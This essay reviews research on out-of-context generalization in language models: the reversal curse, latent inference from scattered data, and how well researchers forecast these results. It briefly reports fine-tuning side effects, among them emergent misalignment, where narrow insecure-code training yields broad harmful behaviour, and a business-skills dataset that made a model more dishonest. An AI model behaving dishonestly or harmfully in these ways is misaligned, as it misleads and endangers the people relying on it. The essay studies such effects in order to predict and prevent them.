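# What researchers predicted before experiments on out-of-context generalization in language models

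## What out-of-context generalization is, and what counts as a recorded prediction

A large language model is a program that continues text. In pretraining, its developers adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, using an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen dataset, usually to teach the model a task or a way of responding. After training, the model can't consult the documents it was trained on, and only their effect on its weights remains. When a user asks a question, the model uses only its weights and the context, which is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far in reply.

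Out-of-context generalization happens when training on one kind of text changes how a model answers questions of a very different kind, though nothing in the prompt suggests the change. The best-defined case is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model reaches a conclusion from facts in its training data, although neither the facts nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt or the output. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a short primer from the research group Truthful AI, Evans (2026) traces the phrase "out-of-context" to Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues, and the first definition to a 2023 paper of his own.

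### Two facts and a chatbot

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented a company, Latent AI, and a chatbot, Pangolin. They fine-tuned models on documents that gave two facts separately: Latent AI makes Pangolin, and Pangolin answers in German. Then they prompted the models to respond as Latent AI's assistant would to a question, for example about today's weather. The correct reply is in German, but the prompt mentions neither Pangolin nor German, so the model has to combine the two facts from its training. The researchers also did not let the model write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before its answer.

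If the same two sentences are in the prompt, the model can read both premises and combine them in its reply. Evans (2023) said in a December talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, that GPT-4 did simple deductions of this kind very easily. When the premises are in separate training documents, he saw two ways a model might still succeed. It might recall both facts while computing the answer and combine them internally, or training might already have combined them into a single fact that it can recall. Neither way produces written reasoning to inspect. He thought step-by-step recall very unlikely for long chains of deductions, since a model would have to retrieve a hundred premises in turn.

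Models in 2023 were bad at this. When Berglund and colleagues repeated each description of a chatbot 300 times in the fine-tuning set, GPT-3 scored at most 6% on questions that named the chatbot, compared with 2% without fine-tuning, a difference they attributed to noise. When they used 300 paraphrases instead, the score rose to 17%. On the two-step version, the best model scored 9%. Later models do better. Ryan Greenblatt reported in 2025 that recent models can answer two- and three-step questions without writing anything out, and Evans recommends that work first in his primer. Evans concedes that researchers often don't know whether a model has reasoned or memorised the answer, which is one good reason to use a made-up company in the test.

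Models can also infer a rule from many examples. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model only on distances between known cities and a place labelled City 50337, and the model could then say that the place was Paris. This is latent inference, which means working out and stating a hidden rule or fact that no single training example reveals. Behaviour can generalize too. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, produces broad harmful behaviour. Models sometimes fail to make a generalization that a person would make. In the reversal curse, a model trained on "A is B" cannot answer questions that need "B is A".

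### Why reading the data is not enough

If specialists could predict from a fine-tuning dataset how it would change a model, they could reject harmful data before training. Otherwise they have to train the model and then test it, without always knowing what to test for. Treutlein and colleagues consider a developer who deletes every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data but leaves enough hints for the model to infer it. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, cite a commercial example in which a dataset of business skills used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, though nothing about the data had suggested it was risky.

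Ye and colleagues also tested how well specialists could predict the effects of such data. They gave 25 machine-learning researchers nine fine-tuning datasets each and asked which of eight behaviours each dataset would bring out. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, they had 168 guesses, of which 63% were right, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. The datasets came from a search for side effects that a reader would miss, so the figure probably understates how well researchers would do on ordinary data. The result does show that data can look harmless to experts and still change a model.

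There is evidence that the spread is more orderly than this suggests. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice in others, such as home repair. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the two rates fell close to a straight line, and for each pair of domains the line was roughly the same across models and training settings. When they fitted the line without one of the models and then predicted that model's results, the median share of variance explained was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for excessive flattery, the other behaviour they tried. This regularity is useful, but it can't predict the outcome from the dataset alone, because the model must first be fine-tuned and tested for how strongly it has picked up the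 behaviour in the training domain. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) work on the harder problem of prediction before training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, they write that inspecting the data at face value "often does not settle" whether broad misbehaviour will emerge.

### Four grades of record

How foreseeable these results were depends on what people expected before seeing them, and the evidence about that varies greatly in quality. Once people know an outcome, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This tendency, called hindsight bias, can also distort their memory of what they believed beforehand, so it matters a good deal when they recorded their predictions.

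In a hypothetical study, a team fine-tunes a model on a thousand recipes that contain no meat and never mention its absence. The model then generates objections to leather shoes.

The weakest record is a *stated surprise*, an author's remark, made after the result, that it was unexpected. Such a remark shows that the author, looking back, thinks the result conflicts with what they had believed. It does not show how confident they had been, or whether they had considered the question before seeing the result. Berglund and colleagues, for example, write in their abstract that models succeed at out-of-context reasoning "to our surprise", but do not indicate what score they would have guessed. Three months later, Evans told an audience that model size seemed to matter "less than we expected". Both remarks may be accurate, but readers have no way to check them.

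Next comes the *recalled poll*, an informal question that someone asks colleagues before a result and reports later from memory, such as "I asked five people at lunch, and I think four of them said nothing would happen." This is better evidence because the question was asked while the answer was still open, and the opinions aren't the author's own. But the exact wording is lost, and the author may remember the doubters more easily because they were wrong. Sometimes nobody's answer is collected at all. In his 2023 talk, Evans described the two-document set-up and asked his listeners to guess silently whether models could manage it, so there are no guesses to compare with the result.

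A *blind forecast* is a prediction by someone who does not know the result, even if the person asking does. For example, "Thirty researchers who had not heard about the leather read a description of the recipes and put the chance of such an objection at 8%." Because the forecasters don't know the result, their predictions are useful even if they were made after the experiment. They can show, as a number, what informed people would have expected. The weakness is that the person asking knows the result when choosing which result to ask about, how to describe the experiment, and what alternatives to list. Asking about leather also suggests a possibility that the respondents might never have considered.

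Ye and colleagues ran a blind forecast of this type, in which participants chose from eight behaviours. The study also recorded stated surprise: the researchers revealed the answers and asked participants to rate their surprise from 1 to 5. On the datasets that an automated measure rated hardest to read, participants guessed only 5 points better than chance, yet their average surprise was 3.4. On the easiest datasets, where they beat chance by 24 points, it was 2.7. People who know they are guessing have little to be surprised about, so mild surprise is weak evidence that they predicted the result.

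The strongest record is an *advance forecast*, a dated prediction recorded before anyone knows the result: "On 2 March, a week before training began, a colleague posted a 15% chance that the model would object to leather." Knowledge of the outcome cannot have shaped the number, the wording of the question or the decision to ask it. But somebody has to think of the question. A team that expected training on recipes to have no wider effect would probably not have asked about leather, so some of the most startling results may be missing from any set of advance forecasts. We also learn little about a forecaster from a single forecast, and one colleague's 15% does not show what the rest of the field believed.

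### Registering a test, registering a hypothesis, collecting forecasts

Pre-registration means fixing hypotheses, tests or forecasts in a dated record before seeing the data. Because the term covers all three, readers may assume that someone predicted the result of a "pre-registered" study, when often nobody did.

Registering a test commits a team to a method but doesn't require it to predict the outcome. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, describe the usual procedure in the experimental sciences: researchers fill in a form on a platform such as OSF or AsPredicted, stating their sampling plan, exclusions, outcome measures and statistical models, and the platform time-stamps it. For machine learning, they propose filing twice, once before training any model and again before using the test data. This guards against choosing whichever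 measure makes the results look best. The recipe team could commit to counting objections to leather in 500 answers, before and after fine-tuning, without knowing which count would be higher.

A registered hypothesis adds a direction to the study plan, such as that the fine-tuned model will object more often. Registration forms ask for both plans and hypotheses, which is partly why people confuse the two. According to *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* (2022), predictions in registered studies usually give a direction, sometimes with a relative effect size, and researchers then check them with a significance test. This doesn't record how confident the researchers were. One team may register a hypothesis it thinks nearly certain and another may register a long shot, and the two filings will look the same.

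Forecasts record what people expect a study to find, and they can come from people with no stake in it. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, argue for collecting forecasts systematically in the social sciences, so that researchers can compare a finding with the average expert prediction and confirm that it was unexpected. In machine learning, *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) mentions several workshops at major conferences that accepted only pre-registered work. However, a registered plan need not include a prediction of the results.

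Scoring rules can also change after predictions are recorded, as they did in the survey by Ye and colleagues. They had planned to count a guess as correct only if it named the behaviour that the search had aimed for. After the survey closed, they found that many datasets brought out several of the eight behaviours, and they decided to accept any of those. Accuracy rose from 21%, against 12.5% by chance, to 63%, against 50% by chance. The change seems reasonable, and they report both figures and reach the same conclusion from each. But the guesses were the same in both cases, and a reader who saw only the 21% would get a rather different impression of how much researchers can foresee than one who saw only the 63%.

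### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who was concerned with weather forecasts when he wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Take the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square it, and average over all the forecasts:

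$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability for event $i$, $y_i$ is its outcome and $N$ is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. Suppose a researcher gives the leather objection a 10% chance. If the model objects, the score is $(0.1 - 1)^2 = 0.81$. If it doesn't, the score is $(0.1 - 0)^2 = 0.01$. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

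Because the score squares the error, a forecaster who shades a probability up or down to look bold or cautious should expect a worse score. If a forecaster believes the chance is $q$ but announces $p$, the expected score is $(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$, which is smallest, and therefore best, when $p$ equals $q$.

Scores need a baseline for comparison. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark in which each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will noticeably increase a given failure. About 22% of the test questions resolve as yes, so a forecaster who answered 22% every time would score about 0.17 without reading any of the data.

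Judging a forecaster also takes many predictions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives events a 10% chance will get a poor Brier score of 0.81 on about one in ten of them. If one of ten such events occurs, the average score is 0.09, which is respectable. If three occur, the average is 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time.

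## The reversal curse: surprise reported after the result

There is no forecast of the reversal curse to compare with the result. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a language model fine-tuned on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" could not answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" They called the failure surprising, but almost everything on record about what people expected dates from after that result.

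### How the effect turned up

According to the contribution notes, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland discovered the effect while working on *Taken out of context*, the earlier paper about Pangolin and Latent AI. All seven people who wrote the new paper had contributed to it. Both papers came out in September 2023, and the earlier one already contains the finding. In a list of limitations, Berglund and colleagues report that a model fine-tuned on a sentence naming Johann Xavier Smith as mayor of Icardsville in 2014 did not produce his name when prompted with "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". They already called this the Curse of Reversal and cited a manuscript in preparation from August. They present it as something they discovered, and they don't say what they had expected, either in that passage or in the main text.

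The phrase "to our surprise" in that paper's abstract refers to the chatbot task, where the models did better than the team expected. The same group reported an unexpected success and an unexpected failure in one month. Models could sometimes combine two facts from separate documents, but they could not reverse a single fact. A colleague who expected more of out-of-context reasoning after the first result would have predicted the second less accurately.

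Balesni and Stickland also built the first version of what became the new paper's third experiment, which probably comes closest to showing how they ran into the effect. The team fine-tuned models from Meta's Llama-1 family on 1,100 question-and-answer pairs written as instructions. For 1,000 of the pairs they added a worked example, the question followed by its answer, and they tested the models on the other 100. When the instructions put the question before the answer, the models got more than 80% right. When the instructions put the answer first ("give this answer when you see this question"), they got less than 7% right, which the team attributed to chance. Anyone writing such instructions might choose the second wording and then find that the training had apparently done nothing.

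Two other groups found the same failure at about the same time. Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training documents influence a model's output and found that documents with the two items in the opposite order had far less influence. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch on synthetic data and found that the models completely failed to reverse what they had learned.

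### What the models could and could not do

For the main experiment, the team used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, each with a description meant to fit only that person, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". Because these people don't exist, they can't have appeared in any model's pretraining data. The training data always gave the name first for 30 facts and the description first for another 30. For a third set of 30, it included both orders, in separate documents. The team wrote every fact in 30 different ways without changing its order, then tested the fine-tuned models with wordings that weren't in the training data.

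The largest model was the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. When its training data put the description before the name, it gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time and the right description for a name 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 0.0% of the time. The 50.0% is low partly because scoring required an exact match, which is harder for a long description than for a name. Choosing at random among 30 names would have given the right name about 3.3% of the time.

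A score of zero could still hide some learning, since the model might have made the right name likelier without making it the likeliest. So the team compared two quantities:

$$\log P(\text{correct name} \mid \text{description}) \quad \text{and} \quad \log P(\text{random name} \mid \text{description})$$

If the model had learned anything about the reverse direction, it should give the correct name a higher probability than a random name. "The Reversal Curse" compared the two probabilities for four sizes of GPT-3, with three fine-tuning runs each. None of the 12 runs showed a significant difference on either of two statistical tests. The smallest p-value was 0.07, and in that run the random name was likelier than the correct one. The random name was slightly likelier in 11 of the 12 runs. Those runs share the same 30 facts, so they aren't 11 independent pieces of evidence, but they make it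 hard to argue that the tests were too weak to detect a real effect.

When the team put the fact in the prompt instead, GPT-3 models of all four sizes reversed it 97% to 100% of the time.

The test on real people is weaker evidence. The team took 1,000 popular celebrities from the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it to name a child of each parent, and it named the celebrity 33% of the time, where one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. (A figure caption in the same paper gives 28%.) The team asked the reverse question only about parents whom GPT-4 had already named, so on those pairs the comparison is 100% against 33%. They note that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which would lower the reverse score for a different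 reason, but they found the same gap in Llama-1 models that had no such training. They couldn't see the pretraining data for any of these models, and they call their conclusions from this test tentative.

### What the authors wrote about their expectations

The paper contains no forecast, poll or registered hypothesis in its main text or appendices. The phrases below come closest to a prediction.

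| Phrase | What it is about | Grade as a record of expectation |
|---|---|---|
| "surprising failure of generalization" | The main result | Stated surprise, without saying whose |
| "such a basic form of generalization that it seems trivial" | What a person does after learning a fact | Not a prediction about models |
| "intuitively more likely to appear" | The reversed sentence, in a body of text that has the original | A reason to expect success, undated |
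| "We expect pretrained models have already been exposed to this pattern" | Facts stated in both orders in pretraining data | An expectation about the data only |
| "we set out to prove a negative result" | The purpose of the experiments | An aim recalled later, probably formed after the discovery |
| "tests and confirms a closely related prediction" | What the findings of Grosse and colleagues imply | An undated inference from another team's results |

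Only the first is a statement of surprise, and it is weaker than the "to our surprise" of the earlier paper because it names nobody who was surprised. "Seems trivial" is there to emphasize how odd the result is. "We set out to prove a negative result" suggests the team was not surprised, since they had already seen the effect and were trying to establish it by the time they designed the full set of experiments. If anyone on the team was surprised, it was probably Balesni and Stickland during the earlier project, but the team did not record in the new paper what those two had expected.

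The abstract of *The Reversal Curse* for the machine-learning workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" described the result as "a basic failure of logical deduction". The later abstract omits that phrase but keeps "surprising". The change matters because it would be much more surprising for a system that can deduce B from A to suddenly fail to do so than for a system trained to imitate text to miss a pattern in that text. One reader objected online that "A is B" often doesn't reverse, since "the apple is red" does not give "red is the apple".

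### What the design suggests

The team tried several things that might have made reversal work, but the reverse direction failed every time. They included the 30 facts in both orders so that models could learn that facts tend to appear both ways round. They used paraphrases because the chatbot experiments had failed without them and succeeded with them. They tried 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on a small GPT-3 model, and 12 on a Llama-1 model, in case the training settings were the problem. They also tried a dataset of 40,000 documents, and prompt tuning, a method that trains a short prefix to the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

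This could equally mean that the team thought reversal should work and kept looking for the right conditions, or that it was sure of the failure and wanted to answer critics in advance. An author's remark online fits the second reading better. Asked why they hadn't simply trained on reversed text, the author explained that they had been looking for counterexamples, meaning set-ups in which a model learns the reverse without ever seeing B before A. Reversed text would have broken that condition.

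The effort the authors put in is weak evidence of how confident they were. They put the cost of the sweeps and queries through OpenAI's interface at about $100 for each of the first two experiments, and it is sensible to spend $100 on checking something with a 5% chance of working. Paraphrases had helped with the chatbots, which was a reasonable argument that they would help here too. Someone could have written down how likely that was before the results showed that they didn't help.

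### Whether people had seen it coming

When Berglund, Tong and colleagues posted their introduction on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, readers disagreed about whether the result was a surprise. One wrote that they had thought it "pretty obvious" when they read the title. Another would have "confidently predicted the opposite result for the largest models", because they had assumed that a model stores the link between Tom Cruise and his mother abstractly and can state it in either direction. The commenter who had complained about apples conceded that, if asked beforehand, they would probably have guessed that models could do this. That admission is stronger evidence than the other two comments because it went against the commenter's own argument.

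On 24 September 2023, after the paper was public, Neel Nanda, who studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks, wrote that he found the result "pretty unsurprising". He argued that to complete "A is", the model must recognise A among all possible inputs and connect it to B among all possible outputs. He compared this to an entry in a look-up table. Going from B to A requires recognising B and producing A, which is a separate entry, and fine-tuning on "A is B" reinforces only the first. *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (2023), a blog post of 18 October, similarly argues that the curse concerns how models look up knowledge, not how they reason. Its author also recalls not being very surprised.

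Two reasonable theories led to opposite predictions. One predicts failure because each training update raises the probability of some words given the words before them, and nothing in "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." trains the model to produce "Daphne Barrington". Berglund and colleagues sketch this explanation themselves. The other theory, based on what trained models seem to know, is that they should succeed, since people often write facts in both orders and a good imitator should learn to do so too. Another commenter pointed out that the result counts against the idea that language models simply simulate people, since a simulated person who knew that A is B could answer such an easy question. Both theories were available before September 2023, but we can't tell from the thread which one a given reader would have applied then, and it is easy to say "I would have predicted it"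 after seeing the result.

Someone who appears to be an author replied to the reader who found the result obvious, writing that they had discussed the question with "a number of AI researchers" before publication and that "many of them were surprised". This is the closest thing to a poll in the record. It is unclear from the reply whether the researchers answered the question before hearing the result, which would make this a recalled poll, or only reacted to the finding, which would make it a second-hand report of surprise. "A number" and "many" also can't be turned into a percentage.

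Nobody in the thread points to a dated prediction of the result. The closest lead came from a commenter called alice wanderland, who had wondered about the phenomenon since the "ROME paper" mentioned it. In that paper, which first appeared in 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues described a method for changing a single fact inside a model's weights. Berglund and colleagues also cite the paper, for the finding that such an edit does not carry over to the reverse direction. The finding concerned edits rather than ordinary training and was not itself a forecast, but a reader who took it seriously could have made the right forecast a year early.

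Others said they had known about the failure earlier, but gave no date or only a very loose one. One commenter had "noticed this a while ago". Another had once asked ChatGPT what work won Ed Witten the Fields Medal in 1990, and it replied that he had never won one. When asked who won that year, it included him. This baffled the commenter, who drew no general rule from it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, called the failure an error "that has endured for decades". If the older failures he has in mind are of the same kind, the warning is much older than language models, but a general doubt about neural networks is less specific than a prediction that GPT-3 would score near 0% on reversed facts.

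The authors' remarks suggest why so few predictions were recorded. One author thought that if nobody had noticed the curse, it probably did little harm in practice. An author also called it "a basic result once you start exploring this space" and noted that three projects had found it independently. The curse seems to have been easy to find once people started looking, but hard to think of beforehand, and people rarely write down forecasts about questions they haven't thought of.

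The thread does contain some forecasts, though they concern the next experiments. A commenter asked why training on reversed text wouldn't fix the problem, several others expected that it would, and an author agreed. An author also wrote that models that read in both directions, such as Google's BERT, probably don't have the problem. Nobody gave probabilities for these forecasts. One reader predicted, without knowing the result, that a weaker model such as OpenAI's Ada would behave differently from GPT-3. An author replied that they had already fine-tuned Ada and found the curse there too. The same reader predicted that order would matter less if the facts were in the pretraining data of a strong model. The authors expected otherwise, and cited a study by Grosse and colleagues of pretrained models with up to 52 billion weights.

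### When reversal succeeds

The follow-up experiments came out as forecast. BERT learns by filling in missing words using the text on both sides, so training on "A is B" also trains it to complete "_ is B". *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) reports that BERT is immune to the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) likewise attributes the failure partly to the training objective, meaning what the model has to predict. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, while leaving chosen strings such as names intact. Their models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. They also argue that more ordinary data won't fix the problem, because most facts are rare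 and a rare fact may never appear in the reverse order.

A forecaster in August 2023 would therefore have needed a more precise question than "Can a language model trained on 'A is B' answer 'B is A'?" The answer was no for GPT-3 trained only on the forward direction, but yes for BERT, for models also trained on reversed text, and for GPT-3 with the fact in its prompt. A forecaster who said "yes, models can reverse facts" would have been right or wrong depending on details that few people would have thought to specify. Answering "no" for Nanda's reason would have led to correct predictions in all of these cases, because his reason concerns what the training reinforces.

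Theoretical work has since made that reason more precise, at least for simplified models. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* attributes the curse to asymmetric weights, meaning that strengthening the link from A to B during training need not strengthen the link from B to A. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) includes a proof that, under its assumptions, training on the forward relation alone leaves the weights that would store the reverse relation at zero, so the model doesn't prefer the correct answer to any wrong one. This matches the 12 log-probability comparisons from 2023, in which the correct name was no likelier than a random one. The title also claims a way around the problem for models that, like GPT-3, predict text from left to right.

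Other researchers doubt that the successful models make the inference people had expected, from "A is B" to "B is A". In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) used four sets of reversal tasks to test training methods that hide words and ask the model to restore them. Reversal worked only where training had explicitly made the model predict the item it would later have to name. The models' internal representations showed little sign of a single fact that could be read in either direction. The evidence fitted two separate entries, one for each direction, which would mean that even the models that pass the test learned both statements rather than inferring one from the other.

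## Inferring hidden structure from scattered data: a poll recalled in an interview

Owain Evans says he asked researchers to predict the results of *Connecting the Dots*, which Johannes Treutlein announced on the AI Alignment Forum on 21 June 2024, before telling them what the experiments had found. He asked whether a language model could work out a hidden rule when each training document held only a little evidence for it. For most of the results, he says, they answered no. The only record of their answers is a remark in a podcast two months after the announcement. It is unclear whether anyone asked colleagues to predict the reversal curse in the same way.

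### From single data points to a stated rule

The easiest of the paper's five tasks to follow uses functions of whole numbers. The team chose 19 functions, such as adding 14, or dividing by 3 and rounding down, and named each with six random letters. A basic training document was a short Python program that printed one function's value at one input, followed by the output. For example, a program might print rkadzu(19), with the output 6. That fits "divide by 3 and round down", "subtract 13" and "always answer 6", so the model can only learn what rkadzu does by combining many documents.

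The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 ten times, each time on 96,000 documents with new function names. Then they asked the models to define the function rkadzu in Python. The prompt contained no examples, the models could not write out any reasoning, and no training document had asked for a definition. About half of the documents gave practice at combining eight of the functions, for instance by adding two outputs. The team included this practice because they wanted to test combinations of the other functions and found the test too hard without it. *Connecting the Dots* describes this as the only case in which they trained on the kind of question they later tested.

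They compared how often a model gave the right definition for a name with how often it gave the same definition when they asked about a different name. A model that answers "x + 14" to everything would score the same on both. A model that picked among the 19 functions at random would be right about 5% of the time.

GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions, though unevenly. It defined x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no ability to define x + 5, often answering with a near miss such as x + 2. The team doesn't know why the two differ, but suggests some possible reasons, including noise. The models also struggled with functions that multiply and then add. The team repeated the experiment with larger constants, in case GPT-3.5 had seen too many small ones in pretraining, and the models could define even x + 883.

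The models could also name an input that would produce a given output, although training had always shown the input first. The team guesses that the reversal curse did not prevent this because the curse concerns arbitrary links between new names, like the one between Uriah Hawthorne and his composition, whereas a model can already do simple arithmetic in reverse. The models could also pick out which of five names belonged to a given function. That test put all five names in the prompt, so a model could go from each name to its function, the direction it had learned, and compare. Neither result is strong evidence against Nanda's view that a model stores each direction as a separate entry.

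### Cities, unnamed functions and parities

In the city task, the training data gave distances and compass directions between known cities and five hidden ones, with labels like City 50337. The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The known cities were at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, and the team added up to 200 km of random error to each distance before rounding it. A place 11,800 km from Santiago could be anywhere on a huge circle around Santiago, so one document narrows down the location very little. After about 5,000 documents per hidden city, GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time when the team asked open-ended questions. Guessing at random among the five would be right 20% of the time. GPT-3.5 also put 57% probability on the right local food, out of five options from that country and its neighbours, which requires working out the country.

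Two features of the design made this easier. Every prompt, in training and testing, described the model as working for a GPS company that gives cities coded labels, which indicated what kind of answer to give. The team also deliberately chose famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities.

The mixture-of-functions task removes the functions' names. Each document showed three inputs with their outputs, all from one of two functions that the team had picked for that training run, such as x − 1 and 3x. Nothing indicated that there were two functions. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. The team then listed five functions, asked the model which ones it could have been using, and counted only the exact pair as correct. The models did poorly on this, though better than the baseline.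 Evans later called the result "not that impressive" and said the task was meant to rule out theories, in particular that a model needs a name to attach the hidden rule to. *Tell me about yourself*, a later paper from his group, extends the method to a model's own tendencies.

The other task, besides the coins, used eight hidden variables, each equal to 0 or 1. Each training document gave only whether the sum of several of them was odd or even. If three variables have an odd sum, any one of them could still be 0 or 1. When asked directly for the values, GPT-3.5 put 80% probability on the correct ones on average, compared with a baseline of at most about 50%.

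### How little one flip says

The coin task best illustrates why a researcher might have predicted that models would fail to infer hidden structure from scattered data. It used four coins with meaningless names. Two were fair, one favoured heads, and one favoured tails by the same amount. The favoured side came up 70% of the time in half of the training runs and 80% in the other half. Each document reported a single flip.

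Suppose you know that a coin lands heads either 70% or 80% of the time, and you think both equally likely. You see one flip, and it is heads. By Bayes' rule, the odds become

$$\frac{P(\text{80\% coin} \mid \text{heads})}{P(\text{70\% coin} \mid \text{heads})} = \frac{0.8}{0.7} \approx 1.14$$

so the chance that you have the 80% coin rises from 50% to 53%. If the flip is tails, the odds are 0.2 to 0.3 and the chance falls to 40%. Someone who always made the best guess after one flip would be right 55% of the time.

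Accuracy improves slowly with more flips. Four heads and one tail is exactly the proportion that an 80% coin should give, but the odds favoring it over a 70% coin are (0.8/0.7)⁴ × (0.2/0.3), which is again about 1.14, or a 53% probability. After ten flips the best guess is right about 65% of the time. The team calculated that it takes at least 122 flips to be right 90% of the time and 200 to be right 95%.

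The training data contained enough flips to infer each coin's bias, since each coin had 1,500 documents and the model went through all of them four times. But for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, a model can predict the next flip as well as possible just by producing "heads" 80% of the time after the coin's name. Training doesn't reward it for being able to state that probability. A program that draws random numbers with the right frequency can't describe its own settings, and a forecaster could reasonably have expected the same of a language model. Evans thought people would find the task hard too. He said that if you saw one flip a day for a hundred days, you probably couldn't tell whether the coin was a 70% or an 80% one.

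The models did something in between. When the team asked whether a coin was a 70% or an 80% one, every model favoured 80%, even those trained on the 70% coins. But the models trained on the 80% coins favoured it more strongly. From the strength of this preference, the team could correctly tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 runs and all 8 GPT-4 runs had been trained on. So the models' answers partly reflected their training, although taking a single model's preferred answer would have been wrong half of the time. On easier questions, GPT-3.5 could say which way a coin was biased but couldn't tell a biased coin from a fair one. GPT-4 did very well on both.

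The team had expected the models to reproduce the true frequencies, but the models overshot. For a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, every model gave heads a probability of more than 90%. For the 70% coins, the learned probability was about 82%, so a model that answered "80%" was wrong about the coin's bias but close to the probability it had learned. When the team rescored the answers against the learned frequencies, the results were inconclusive. The team suggests that the overshoot could come from the way OpenAI had trained its chat models, or from some undisclosed feature of its fine-tuning service.

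### Examples in the prompt, and a larger model

An obvious pilot study would have been to put the training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, a method known as in-context learning. The team tried this on GPT-3.5 with up to 200 examples and no written reasoning. It essentially failed on the cities, coins and parities. It beat the baseline on the two function tasks but still did worse overall than fine-tuning. A lack of evidence can't explain the failure on coins, because an ideal reasoner who saw 200 flips would pick the right bias about 95% of the time. A researcher who had tried this first, and who assumed that a model would find a rule harder to extract from separate documents than from a single prompt, would have wrongly predicted failure on most of the paper's tasks.

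The comparison between fine-tuning and prompting favored fine-tuning, which used as many as 32,000 relevant examples. The team also chose its tasks to show off fine-tuning and did not try to improve the prompts. Prompting scores barely rose between 10 examples and 200, which suggests that the number of examples mattered less than it might have. With examples of the city task in its prompt, GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 but still worse than a fine-tuned model.

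The team compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on four tasks, leaving out the 19 functions because of the cost, and GPT-4 did better on all four. On the coins, parities and mixtures, GPT-4 was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage there was in answering new kinds of question about what it had learned. On the cities it was better at both, and its typical error on distances was about 180 km, compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. The team had tuned the training settings only for GPT-3.5, which if anything put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. However, when they repeated the parity task on Meta's Llama 3, the version with 8 billion weights was better at stating the hidden values than the version with 70 billion.

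### What Evans recalled

Michaël Trazzi interviewed Evans on his podcast, The Inside View, in an episode released on 23 August 2024. In the transcript, *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Trazzi asks whether any of the paper's results were surprising, and Evans replies that most of them surprised him. Evans says he had informally polled various alignment researchers beforehand on whether models could do this kind of reasoning, and that for most of the results "they said no". He also says he would like "harder evidence" that the results are really surprising.

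This is a recalled poll, and a better record than anything we have for the reversal curse. The people he asked were presumably well informed. But the remark leaves out nearly everything that one would need to use the answers as evidence:

- how many people he asked, and how many of them said no
- who they were, and whether they already knew of his earlier experiments
- the words he used, and how much of the set-up he described
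- how confident anyone was
- when he asked, and whether any pilot results existed by then
- which results they got right, given that they said no to "most" and not all

One researcher might have said no because she put the chance of success at 45%, and another because he put it at 5%. The poll as Evans describes it counts these as the same answer, but if the experiment then succeeded, her Brier score would be 0.30 and his would be 0.90. The number of people polled matters too. Three out of four and thirty out of forty are both "most" of a group, but only the larger group would provide much evidence about the field.

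The transcript is also edited. The Cognitive Revolution's *Leading Indicators of AI Danger*, a rebroadcast of the same interview, has a fuller transcript that keeps the hesitations. In it, Evans calls another result, some shrewd guesses by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus about why he was testing it, "surprising, but not a shock". The edited version drops that phrase but keeps "moderately surprised" from the same answer. It would therefore be unwise to read much into his exact wording about the poll. His memory is a larger worry, as with any recalled poll.

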